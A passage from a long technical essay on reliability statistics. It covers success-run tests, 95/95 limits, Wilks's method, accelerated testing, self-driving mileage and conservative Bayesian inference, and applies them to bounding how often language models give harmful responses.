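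Standards for particular products can leave less room for choice. ISO 11608-1 covers needle-based injectors, including auto-injectors like the one in Eubanks's example, and ISO (2022) describes it as setting requirements and test methods. A draft amendment, ISO's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2025), would require manufacturers to assess each design specification to identify a device's primary functions, which must at least include delivering an accurate dose. This matters because a reliability figure applies only to the functions the tester checked.

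Under the general device rules, 95/95 is a custom. The law requires a company to have a sound reason for its sample size, so 29 units can be adequate for a minor fault and 59 can be inadequate for a lethal one. But once a company writes 59 into its own procedures, its quality system requires it to follow them or document why it did not.

### Wilks's method and the 59 code runs

Nuclear engineers derived the number 59 differently. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), written for Spain's nuclear regulator, traces their method to Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control. Shewhart wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's output with a stated confidence. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to get such limits from the sorted measurements alone.

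Suppose an engineer measures 59 items drawn at random. Each measurement has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile of the output. The chance that all 59 do so is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the largest measurement has a chance of just over 95% of exceeding that percentile. This holds for any continuous distribution. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the output falls below the largest measurement.

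Around 1990 the German nuclear safety organisation GRS began applying Wilks's method to computer simulations of reactor accidents. In one such accident, the reactor loses its cooling water and the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as how well the fuel conducts heat. For each run, the analyst draws these inputs at random from their distributions and records the peak temperature of the tubes. The highest temperature in 59 runs is the 95/95 limit, and the design meets the criterion if this is below the regulatory maximum, which is 2,200°F in the United States. This amounts to a success-run test in which all 59 runs have to stay below the maximum. With 93 runs, the analyst can use the second-highest temperature, and with 124 the third-highest, just as the longer test plans for physical products allow one or two failures.

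The legal requirement is again looser than the convention. The US rule, as amended in 1988, requires a "high probability" that the calculated results stay within the limits, but gives no number. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted 95% as high enough, mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice. They did not require a confidence level, and compliance with the guide is voluntary. According to Mendizábal Sanz, regulators began to ask for specific probability and confidence levels only after Wilks's method had spread. The 95% confidence level became a regulatory expectation because this popular method could provide it with little computation. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, likewise attributes the method's popularity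 to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

One of critics' two main complaints is that the limit is often far too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the method on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. With 59 values, it gave 2.313, about 41% too high. Mendizábal Sanz considers this tendency an advantage for regulators, because it pushes results closer to the legal maximum and makes a weak design harder to approve.

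The other complaint is that the answer changes too much between repetitions. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, point out that if an analyst repeats the 59 runs with fresh random inputs, the new maximum has an even chance of being higher than the old one. They simulated 1,000 sets of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was about 28. About 940 of the maxima were above the 95th percentile, close to the expected 952, so the guarantee held. But the maxima ranged from 22 to 132, which made the maximum a very poor estimate of the percentile.

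Pál and Makai prefer to count the runs that stay below the legal maximum and calculate a confidence bound on their share, which is close to the Clopper-Pearson approach. This also works when a rule limits several outputs at once, since the analyst can count a run as a failure if any output exceeds its limit. But a short test can still give different results when repeated. If a product's true failure rate is 1% and two laboratories each run 59 trials, they will reach opposite verdicts about 49% of the time.

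They also object that the choice of 95/95 is mathematically arbitrary. The same 59 clean runs support 98% reliability with about 70% confidence, as well as many other combinations of reliability and confidence. If a test report gives the number of trials and failures, readers can calculate whichever combination they need.

### Longer and harsher tests

The engineer on the forum hoped to avoid testing 59 devices. The requirement was 1,000 cycles, and early tests suggested that failures occurred at around 5,000 cycles or later, so the engineer asked whether it would be enough to run three or five devices for much longer.

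It could be, if the devices fail because they wear out and the engineer knows how quickly the risk grows. The usual model is the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of surviving to time t is

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^b)

The parameter η sets the typical lifetime, and the shape parameter b describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If b is 1, an old device that still works is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If b is above 1, the risk rises with age, and if it is below 1, most failures come early.

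Now suppose each device runs for L times its required life. Under the Weibull model, the probability of surviving the longer test is R^(L^b), where R is the reliability over one required life. Putting this into the success-run formula gives

n = ln(1 − C) / (L^b × ln(R))

which is equivalent to the formula that the engineering software company CRGRAPH uses for such tests. For 95/95, running each device for five times its required life reduces the number of devices from 59 to 12 if b is 1, and to 3 if b is 2.

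A wrong value of b can make the claim much weaker than it looks. If the engineer assumes that b is 2, tests three devices for 5,000 cycles each and sees no failures, the formula gives 95% confidence. If b is really 1, the three devices are equivalent to 15 ordinary trials, and the confidence is only 54%. The engineer can't tell from three clean results which value is right, and has to get b from earlier products or from tests that continue until devices fail.

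The formula also works for tests shorter than the required life. In an example from the statistical software company JMP, a manufacturer wants to compare a new product with a standard of 90% survival after 1,000 hours, but can run the test for only 800 hours. Based on experience with similar products, the manufacturer assumes that b is 3, and it allows up to two failures. At 95% confidence, the 800-hour test requires 118 units, compared with 61 for the full 1,000 hours.

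The same reasoning applies to harsher tests. An engineer raises the temperature, load or vibration so that one hour of testing causes as much wear as several hours of normal use. This works only if the harsher conditions speed up the failures that would occur in normal use. If heat melts a part that would otherwise have cracked after years of bending, the test shows little about the cracking.

### What carries over to language models

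The arithmetic of a success-run test applies to any independent pass-or-fail trials, including responses from a language model. But a factory test also depends on a production lot and a specified use, and a model developer has to find equivalents for both.

Injectors from one lot differ because materials and assembly vary. Copies of a language model with the same weights are identical, but their responses vary because the prompts differ and the words are sampled at random. The closest equivalent of a lot is therefore all the responses that one version of the model would give to prompts from the test distribution, with its system instructions, safety filter and sampling settings fixed. Changing any of these creates a new lot, which the old test covers only if the developer can show that the change does not affect the failure rate.

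The specified use is harder to define for a chatbot than for an injector. An injector's label states the dose, the storage conditions and how to use it, and a patient uses each injector once. People can type anything into a chatbot, so the developer has to describe the deployment distribution, including the length of conversations and the tools the model can access. This is more realistic for an assistant that answers questions about one company's expenses policy than for a general-purpose chatbot.

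The Weibull shortcut does not carry over to language models. Answering a prompt does not wear down a model's weights, so the thousandth answer to the same prompt, in a fresh conversation, is no more likely to be harmful than the first. Deliberately difficult prompts may resemble a harsher test, but the developer has no equivalent of a known wear rate to convert failures on those prompts into a failure rate in ordinary use. The developer therefore needs the full number of trials.

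The largest difference is how much harm a 5% failure rate would cause. After 59 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is just under 5%, which would allow about 50 million harmful responses in a billion. Even an unsafe model has a fair chance of passing such a test. A model with the 1.6% failure rate that Angell and colleagues found for single answers from Llama-3.1-8B would pass 39% of tests with 59 independently drawn harmful requests.

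In engineering, 95/95 usually applies to one part of a larger safety case. The reactor calculation assumes that the cooling system has already failed. If that failure had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, a 5% chance of exceeding the temperature limit would mean a combined risk of 1 in 200,000 per year. A device maker that tests a part to 95/95 may also have designed it to withstand much more than normal use, so its actual failure rate can be far below the 5% that testing 59 units can rule out. By contrast, a model may give a harmful response directly to a user's prompt, without a rare accident happening first.

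A developer could still use 95/95 for a single safeguard. Suppose a model produces a harmful response once in 100,000 times, and a separate filter is supposed to block it. The developer tests the filter on 59 harmful responses, drawn at random from those the model produces in use, and the filter blocks all of them. With 95% confidence, the filter blocks at least 95% of such responses, so no more than about 1 response in 2 million would be harmful and reach a user. The 59 examples are difficult to obtain because, at that failure rate, the developer would have to search through about 5.9 million ordinary responses. Examples written for the test might be easier for the filter to recognise.

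## How many trials a strong guarantee needs

The success-run formula gives the number of failure-free trials needed for any target failure rate. The last column of the table shows what each target would mean for a model that gives a billion responses.

| Target failure rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Failures in a billion responses at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
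| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 |

In the opening case, 10,000 clean responses were compatible with about 300,000 failures in a billion. A developer can also start from the number of failures it can tolerate. If the model will give N responses and should produce no more than m harmful ones on average, the test needs about 3N/m clean trials. Allowing 100 harmful responses in a billion requires 30 million trials, and allowing only one requires 3 billion. For a deployment of any size, a limit of one harmful response requires a test three times as large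 as the deployment.

### What the trials cost

The cost of a test with n trials is

cost = n × (g + s × h)

where g is the price of running one trial and grading it automatically, h is the price of one human review, and s is the share of trials that a person reviews. These prices depend on the model, the length of its answers and the expertise of the reviewers. The table assumes one cent for g and two dollars for h, which are round numbers for illustration and not market prices.

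| Target failure rate, 95% confidence | Automatic grading only | A person reviews every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $300 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $30,000 | $6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $30 million | $6 billion |

At one minute per response, human review of 3 million responses takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. A developer can avoid most of this review by sending reviewers only the responses that the automatic grader flags, but the bound then depends on how much harm the grader misses.

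Long trials are expensive even without reviewers. If one run of an AI agent costs $10, a test with no failures for a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 costs about $300,000.

### How a good model fails the test

The table of trials assumes that no failures occur, which is unlikely unless the model's failure rate is far below the target. Suppose the target is 1 in 1,000 and the developer runs 2,995 trials. A model that fails once in 10,000 responses has a tenth of the target rate, but its chance of passing with no failures is only 0.9999^2995, or 74%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000, which is 58 times lower than the target. This factor is close to ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4, for any low target.

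As with the 95/95 test, a longer test that allows some failures gives good models a better chance of passing. Passing any of the four plans below supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the model is twice as good as the target | Chance of passing if it is ten times as good | Times better than the target to pass 95% of the time |
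|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% | 58 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% | 13 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% | 5.7 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.7 |

A developer who expects a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 gains a lot from running 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. If the model's failure rate is only slightly below the target, showing this takes a very large number of trials.

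### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the success-run formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. They treated each mile as a trial and used the 2013 US road death rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the target. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars meet this target would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

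A self-driving car that was 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safer, allowing for some deaths along the way. To have an even chance of showing this with 95% confidence, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 225 years. An 80% chance would require about 11 billion miles and 518 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance for an 80% chance would be 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers would also change during such a long test, as the US rate had already fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

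Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher. The 100 cars could drive this far in two months. But Google's test fleet was in two crashes with injuries in its first 1.3 million miles, so it is optimistic to plan for no failures.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. The wait depends on fleet size, however, and 10,000 cars on the same schedule would drive 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. A fleet that large is practically a deployment, so the public would bear the risk while the developer collected the evidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators can revise as results come in.

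*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Even 20 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The simulated distance would be long enough if the simulator reproduced the situations that kill people on real roads.

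### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has even stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil airliners, and does not consider it excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running a single system.

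Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would also be weak evidence about the rate. If the tester accepted a 5% risk of rejecting a system that met the target, the risk of accepting one ten times worse would be more than 50%. Waiting for three failures would cut that risk to about 1%, but would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

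The problem remains if developers fix each failure and continue testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones, so each fix removes less risk than the one before. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a model after finding a harmful response faces the same problem.

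Engineers have also tried to reach very low rates by combining several imperfect systems. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million executions. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. At lower rates, a test may not reveal this dependence. If two failures coincided once in 10 million hours on average, a century of testing would probably include no joint failures.

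The same problem arises if a developer multiplies a language model's failure rate by the miss rate of its safety filter, because the filter may be worst at recognising the kinds of harm that the model tends to produce. Testing the filter on the model's own harmful responses, as in the earlier example with 59 such responses, avoids assuming independence.

Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input per month. They add that engineers do not usually class systems with such infrequent inputs as real-time systems, and that a digital flight control system receives about ten or more inputs per second.

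Language models are closer to this exception. Developers can run many copies at once, and 3 billion responses amount to less than a day and a half of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, so a chatbot test need not take the centuries calculated for flight-control software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for other software too. The main doubts then became whether the test equipment was working properly and whether the "test oracle", the part that decides if an output is correct (the grader, in a language model test), could be trusted.

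They also deny that their original paper set a numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. In 1993 they cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety systems. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many kinds of software.

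### An even chance of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system that has not failed so far is likely to keep working. Suppose the tester begins with a uniform prior. The chance of n clean trials at a failure rate p is (1 − p)^n, and its average over all rates from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that a system that has passed n trials will pass the next m:

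(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this is just over one half. With a uniform prior on the hourly failure rate, they got exactly one half. After 10,000 clean responses, a model has about an even chance of giving another 10,000 without a failure, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving another billion. For a 95% chance of another billion, the test would need 19 billion clean responses.

The prediction depends on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low rates, the chance of another 10,000 clean responses is about 71%, and the chance of another billion is about 0.3%. That is about 300 times higher than under the uniform prior, but still too low to reassure any developer.

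Littlewood and Strigini concede that assuming complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had a 50% chance of lasting another million. In one of their examples, the person must already give it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test adds only four percentage points, so almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

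### Counting evidence from before the test

Evidence about how engineers designed and checked a system could justify a strong prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) criticises RAND's calculation for leaving out such evidence. Self-driving cars normally include safety subsystems, and if these are the reason for trusting the car, evidence about how they were developed and verified should count alongside the miles driven.

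Such evidence is difficult to turn into a prior. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000" but have no basis for choosing a probability curve over all possible rates. As with the contrast agent, a curve fitted to a few reasonable judgements can imply much more than those judgements support.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed, lets the assessor state a partial belief instead of choosing a complete prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started from an expert who is less than certain of a claim. In later versions, the assessor considers every prior that fits the stated belief, updates each one with the test results, and reports the least favourable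 answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst priors tend to concentrate all their probability on a few points at the ends of the assessor's specified ranges.

Take the engineer with 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, who now wants 95% confidence in the weaker claim of at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After n independent clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least

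0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after 830 trials, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary test. This 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the engineer's belief, so it means something different from the ordinary test's 95%.

The result changes a great deal with the strength of that belief:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 | Confidence after 1,000 clean trials |
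|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 21% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 71% |
| 80% | 1,731 | 91% |
| 90% | 830 | 96% |
| 95% | 0 | 98% |

An engineer whose prior confidence is below about 56% needs more trials than the ordinary test requires. With 95% prior confidence, the engineer needs no trials, because they already believe something stronger than the claim.

The rate in the prior claim matters as much as the confidence. If the engineer is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the test needs 1,494 trials. If the engineer is 90% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000, no number of clean trials is enough. The worst prior then puts all its probability at 1 in 1,000 or just above it, and clean results are almost equally likely at those two rates.

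Prior evidence also does not change how the number of trials grows as the claimed failure rate falls. For a claim of 1 in a million, the engineer with 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower needs about 830,000 clean trials instead of 3 million. Littlewood and Strigini were right that combining evidence would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. To need only a hundredth of the ordinary number of trials, the engineer would have to be almost 95% confident before testing.

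### Prior claims about AI systems

The obvious source of prior confidence in a language model is the record of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform prior to such records. If a development method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, the probability that it will meet the target next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a developer's last five models all had failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000. The probability that the sixth will too is 6/7, or 86%, and the developer then needs about 1,280 clean trials to support a claim that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

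This calculation makes two assumptions that favor the developer. The first is that the failure rates of the earlier models are known, although showing that a rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials for each model. The second is that the sixth model is similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software, and a new language model may have different training data and new abilities, which makes the comparison even harder.

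Researchers have begun to apply related ideas to AI. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses imprecise probability, which replaces a single prior with a set of priors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines the quality of the operating data used in such assessments. Others try to reduce the number of trials by testing mostly where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for that bias, as in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which covers cars and drones.

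*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under conservative Bayesian inference, more clean trials can eventually reduce confidence if the prior evidence is weak and the assessor is unsure whether the trials are independent. As a simplified example, suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a system fails once in 10,000 independent trials. The engineer gives the other 10% to the possibility that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 trials, but that the trials in any one test all pass or all fail together. A system of the first kind has only a 37% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure, while one of the second kind has a 99.9% chance. The engineer's confidence that the system is of the first kind therefore falls from 90% to 77% after 10,000 clean trials, and to about 6% after 50,000.

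## What a clean result shows and how it is misread

### No failures and no risk

By the mid-1990s keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming series of operations without a death or even a complication. Eypasch and colleagues wrote their note on the rule of three partly to remind them that surgeons do sometimes cut a bile duct or puncture a blood vessel in the pelvis during these operations, although neither should ever happen. If an injury happens to one patient in 200, a surgeon who has done 100 operations has a 61% chance of never having caused it and can honestly report a rate of zero.

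*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide for researchers who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking of any report that no harm occurred how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

AI developers have begun to publish similar warnings. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its most capable model, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

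### Taking the bound as an estimate

The opposite mistake is to treat the upper bound as the likely failure rate. Drug regulation comes close to requiring this for side effects that doctors first notice after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to calculate such a side effect's frequency by applying the rule of three to the earlier trials, which can make the effect look more common than it is. If 300 patients took the drug in trials, the rule gives 1 in 100, even for a reaction that affects one patient in 100,000.

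There is no single best estimate of the failure rate after a test of n responses with no failures. The observed rate is zero, the rate that would produce a clean result half the time is about 0.7/n, and the posterior mean under a uniform prior is about 1/n. For 10,000 responses, these estimates are 0, 0.7 and 1 in 10,000, all well below the upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

The bound after a clean test depends only on the number of trials. Suppose a developer runs 300 prompts about explosives and 10,000 about insults, and finds no failures in either set. The bounds are 1% and 0.03%. Someone who read them as estimates would conclude that the model fails 33 times as often on explosives prompts, but the bounds differ only because the developer ran fewer prompts on that topic.

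### Two models with clean results

Suppose one model's true failure rate on harmful requests is 1 in 1,000 and another's is 1 in 100,000. If each answers 520 independently drawn requests, the size of the public AdvBench set, there is about a 59% chance that neither fails, although the first model fails 100 times as often. After two clean results, we can say with 95% confidence that the first model's rate is at most 0.57 percentage points higher than the second's. But the results put no limit on the ratio of the rates, because two very low rates can differ by any factor and still produce two clean tests.

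Tests with a few failures have a similar problem. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. With 520 prompts, the chance is only about 23%, so the tester will usually find no statistically significant difference even though one model is twice as likely to fail. OpenAI reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an image test about hate, but that the drop was not statistically significant. The drop could be due to chance or to a real decline. To show that two models are about equally safe, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes any difference that large.

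Medical researchers often need larger samples for comparisons too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study with a planned sample of 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some of these patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added two comparison groups, one with 10,000 patients.

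### Clean results in many categories

In the earlier example of 20 kinds of harm, the tester checked every response for all of them. Many test suites instead divide their prompts among categories, so each category has far fewer trials than the whole suite. One version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has 2,100 questions, with 300 in each of seven categories. Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.14% for a clean run of that length. For any one category, the bound is 0.99%, about seven times as high.

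A model that gets one question in 200 wrong in one category, and none wrong in the others, has an overall failure rate of 0.07% and a 22% chance of a clean run. If the developer reported only the pooled bound of 0.14%, readers might apply it to the weak category, where the true rate is more than three times as high.

The 0.99% bound holds for all seven categories at once if the developer planned to claim it only when none of them had a failure. To bound the clean categories even when others have failures, the developer needs the correction that Colombi and colleagues describe, which raises the bound to about 1.6%.

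### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur mainly examines how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is unsafe. Her paper is a single-author preprint, and she says the mathematics is elementary and builds on the rule of three. She assumes the failure rates in her examples because developers have published few estimates for their most capable models.

She compares two hypotheses, an unsafe failure rate p_u and an acceptable one p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in n independent trials is

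Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours the acceptable rate.

Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts, with an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000. The unsafe model has a 59.4% chance of a clean result and the acceptable one has a 77.1% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds. Even odds become 0.77 to 1, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

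Kaur's "probability of false certification", 59.4%, is the chance that a model with the unsafe failure rate passes the test. It is easy to misread as the chance that a model that passed is unsafe. That chance also depends on how common unsafe models were before testing, and in this example it is 44%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

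n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

The table shows Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, and the number of trials that give an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing.

| What a clean result achieves | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
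| Unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur wrote partly in response to critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, and the first column supports her. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nearly 14, and an unsafe model has about a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. Seven of the eight test suites she examined have at least 299 prompts. For fairly common harms, a clean result on a suite of ordinary size is therefore good evidence, as long as the trials are close to independent and the grader is accurate.

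The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the acceptable rate, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. With an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, dividing the odds by 10 takes 4,602 clean trials if the acceptable rate is half as high, 2,558 if it is a tenth as high, and 2,302 if it is zero. The 2,995 clean trials behind a 95% bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore divide the odds by only about 4.5 when the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000.

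The required drop in the odds depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the expected loss from releasing an unsafe one is no greater than the expected loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds are even before the test, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. That requires 9,204 clean trials at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. If the developer had good grounds for starting with only a 10% probability that the model was unsafe, a ratio of 0.09 would be enough, which takes 4,813 clean trials.

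Kaur also argues that for very rare harms no feasible benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such harms. The limit of 100,000 trials is her assumption, and it seems low for single responses with automatic grading. At the earlier illustrative price of one cent per trial, a developer could run 3 million trials for $30,000 and lower the threshold for the unsafe rate to about 5 in 10 million. Kaur's limit is more realistic for prompts that experts have to write by hand.

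### A clean result compared with one failure

Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The table applies her formula to a test of 520 prompts and shows how much each outcome changes the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate.

| Higher rate | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
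| 1 in 500 | 1.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.2 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.9 times in favour of the higher rate |

In the first row, both outcomes favour the lower rate. The test would produce about five failures on average at a rate of 1 in 100, and between two and three at 1 in 200. A single failure is below both averages, so it too is evidence for the lower rate.

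Kaur writes that the clean result outweighs the failure, which suggests that one favors the lower rate and the other favors the higher. With 520 prompts, this is true only if the higher rate is below about 1 in 375, and the clean result is the stronger evidence only if that rate is above about 1 in 750. The finding is correct, but a clean result outweighs contrary evidence only in this narrow range. Below it, one failure counts for more, but it can at most double the odds of the higher rate, because that rate is only twice the lower one.

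These comparisons concern how often a model fails, which is a different question from whether it can do something at all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a dangerous task even once shows that a system can do at least that much. A hundred unsuccessful attempts don't show that it can't, since someone else might prompt it better.

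### Claims that a capability is absent

A tester can still make a more limited claim, that the model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some threshold rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set out statistical tests for such claims, including corrections for testing several capabilities at once. They applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations were too weak to support the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

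They also propose a sequential test, in which the tester recalculates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio reaches a preset limit. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the tester compares it with a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the test ends once the likelihood ratio of the threshold rate to the lower rate falls to 1/20. A model at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of reaching that point, however long the test runs. Without any failures (here, successes at the dangerous task), the test ends after 3,327 trials, slightly more than the 2,995 needed for a test of fixed length. Each failure multiplies the ratio by ten, which takes about 2,560 more clean trials to offset.

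A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about 4,470 trials on average. A fixed test that gives it a similar chance of passing would allow two failures and take about 6,300 trials. Unlike in an ordinary success-run test, the tester can check the results after each trial and continue testing, because the stopping rule accounts for these repeated checks.

### What developers publish

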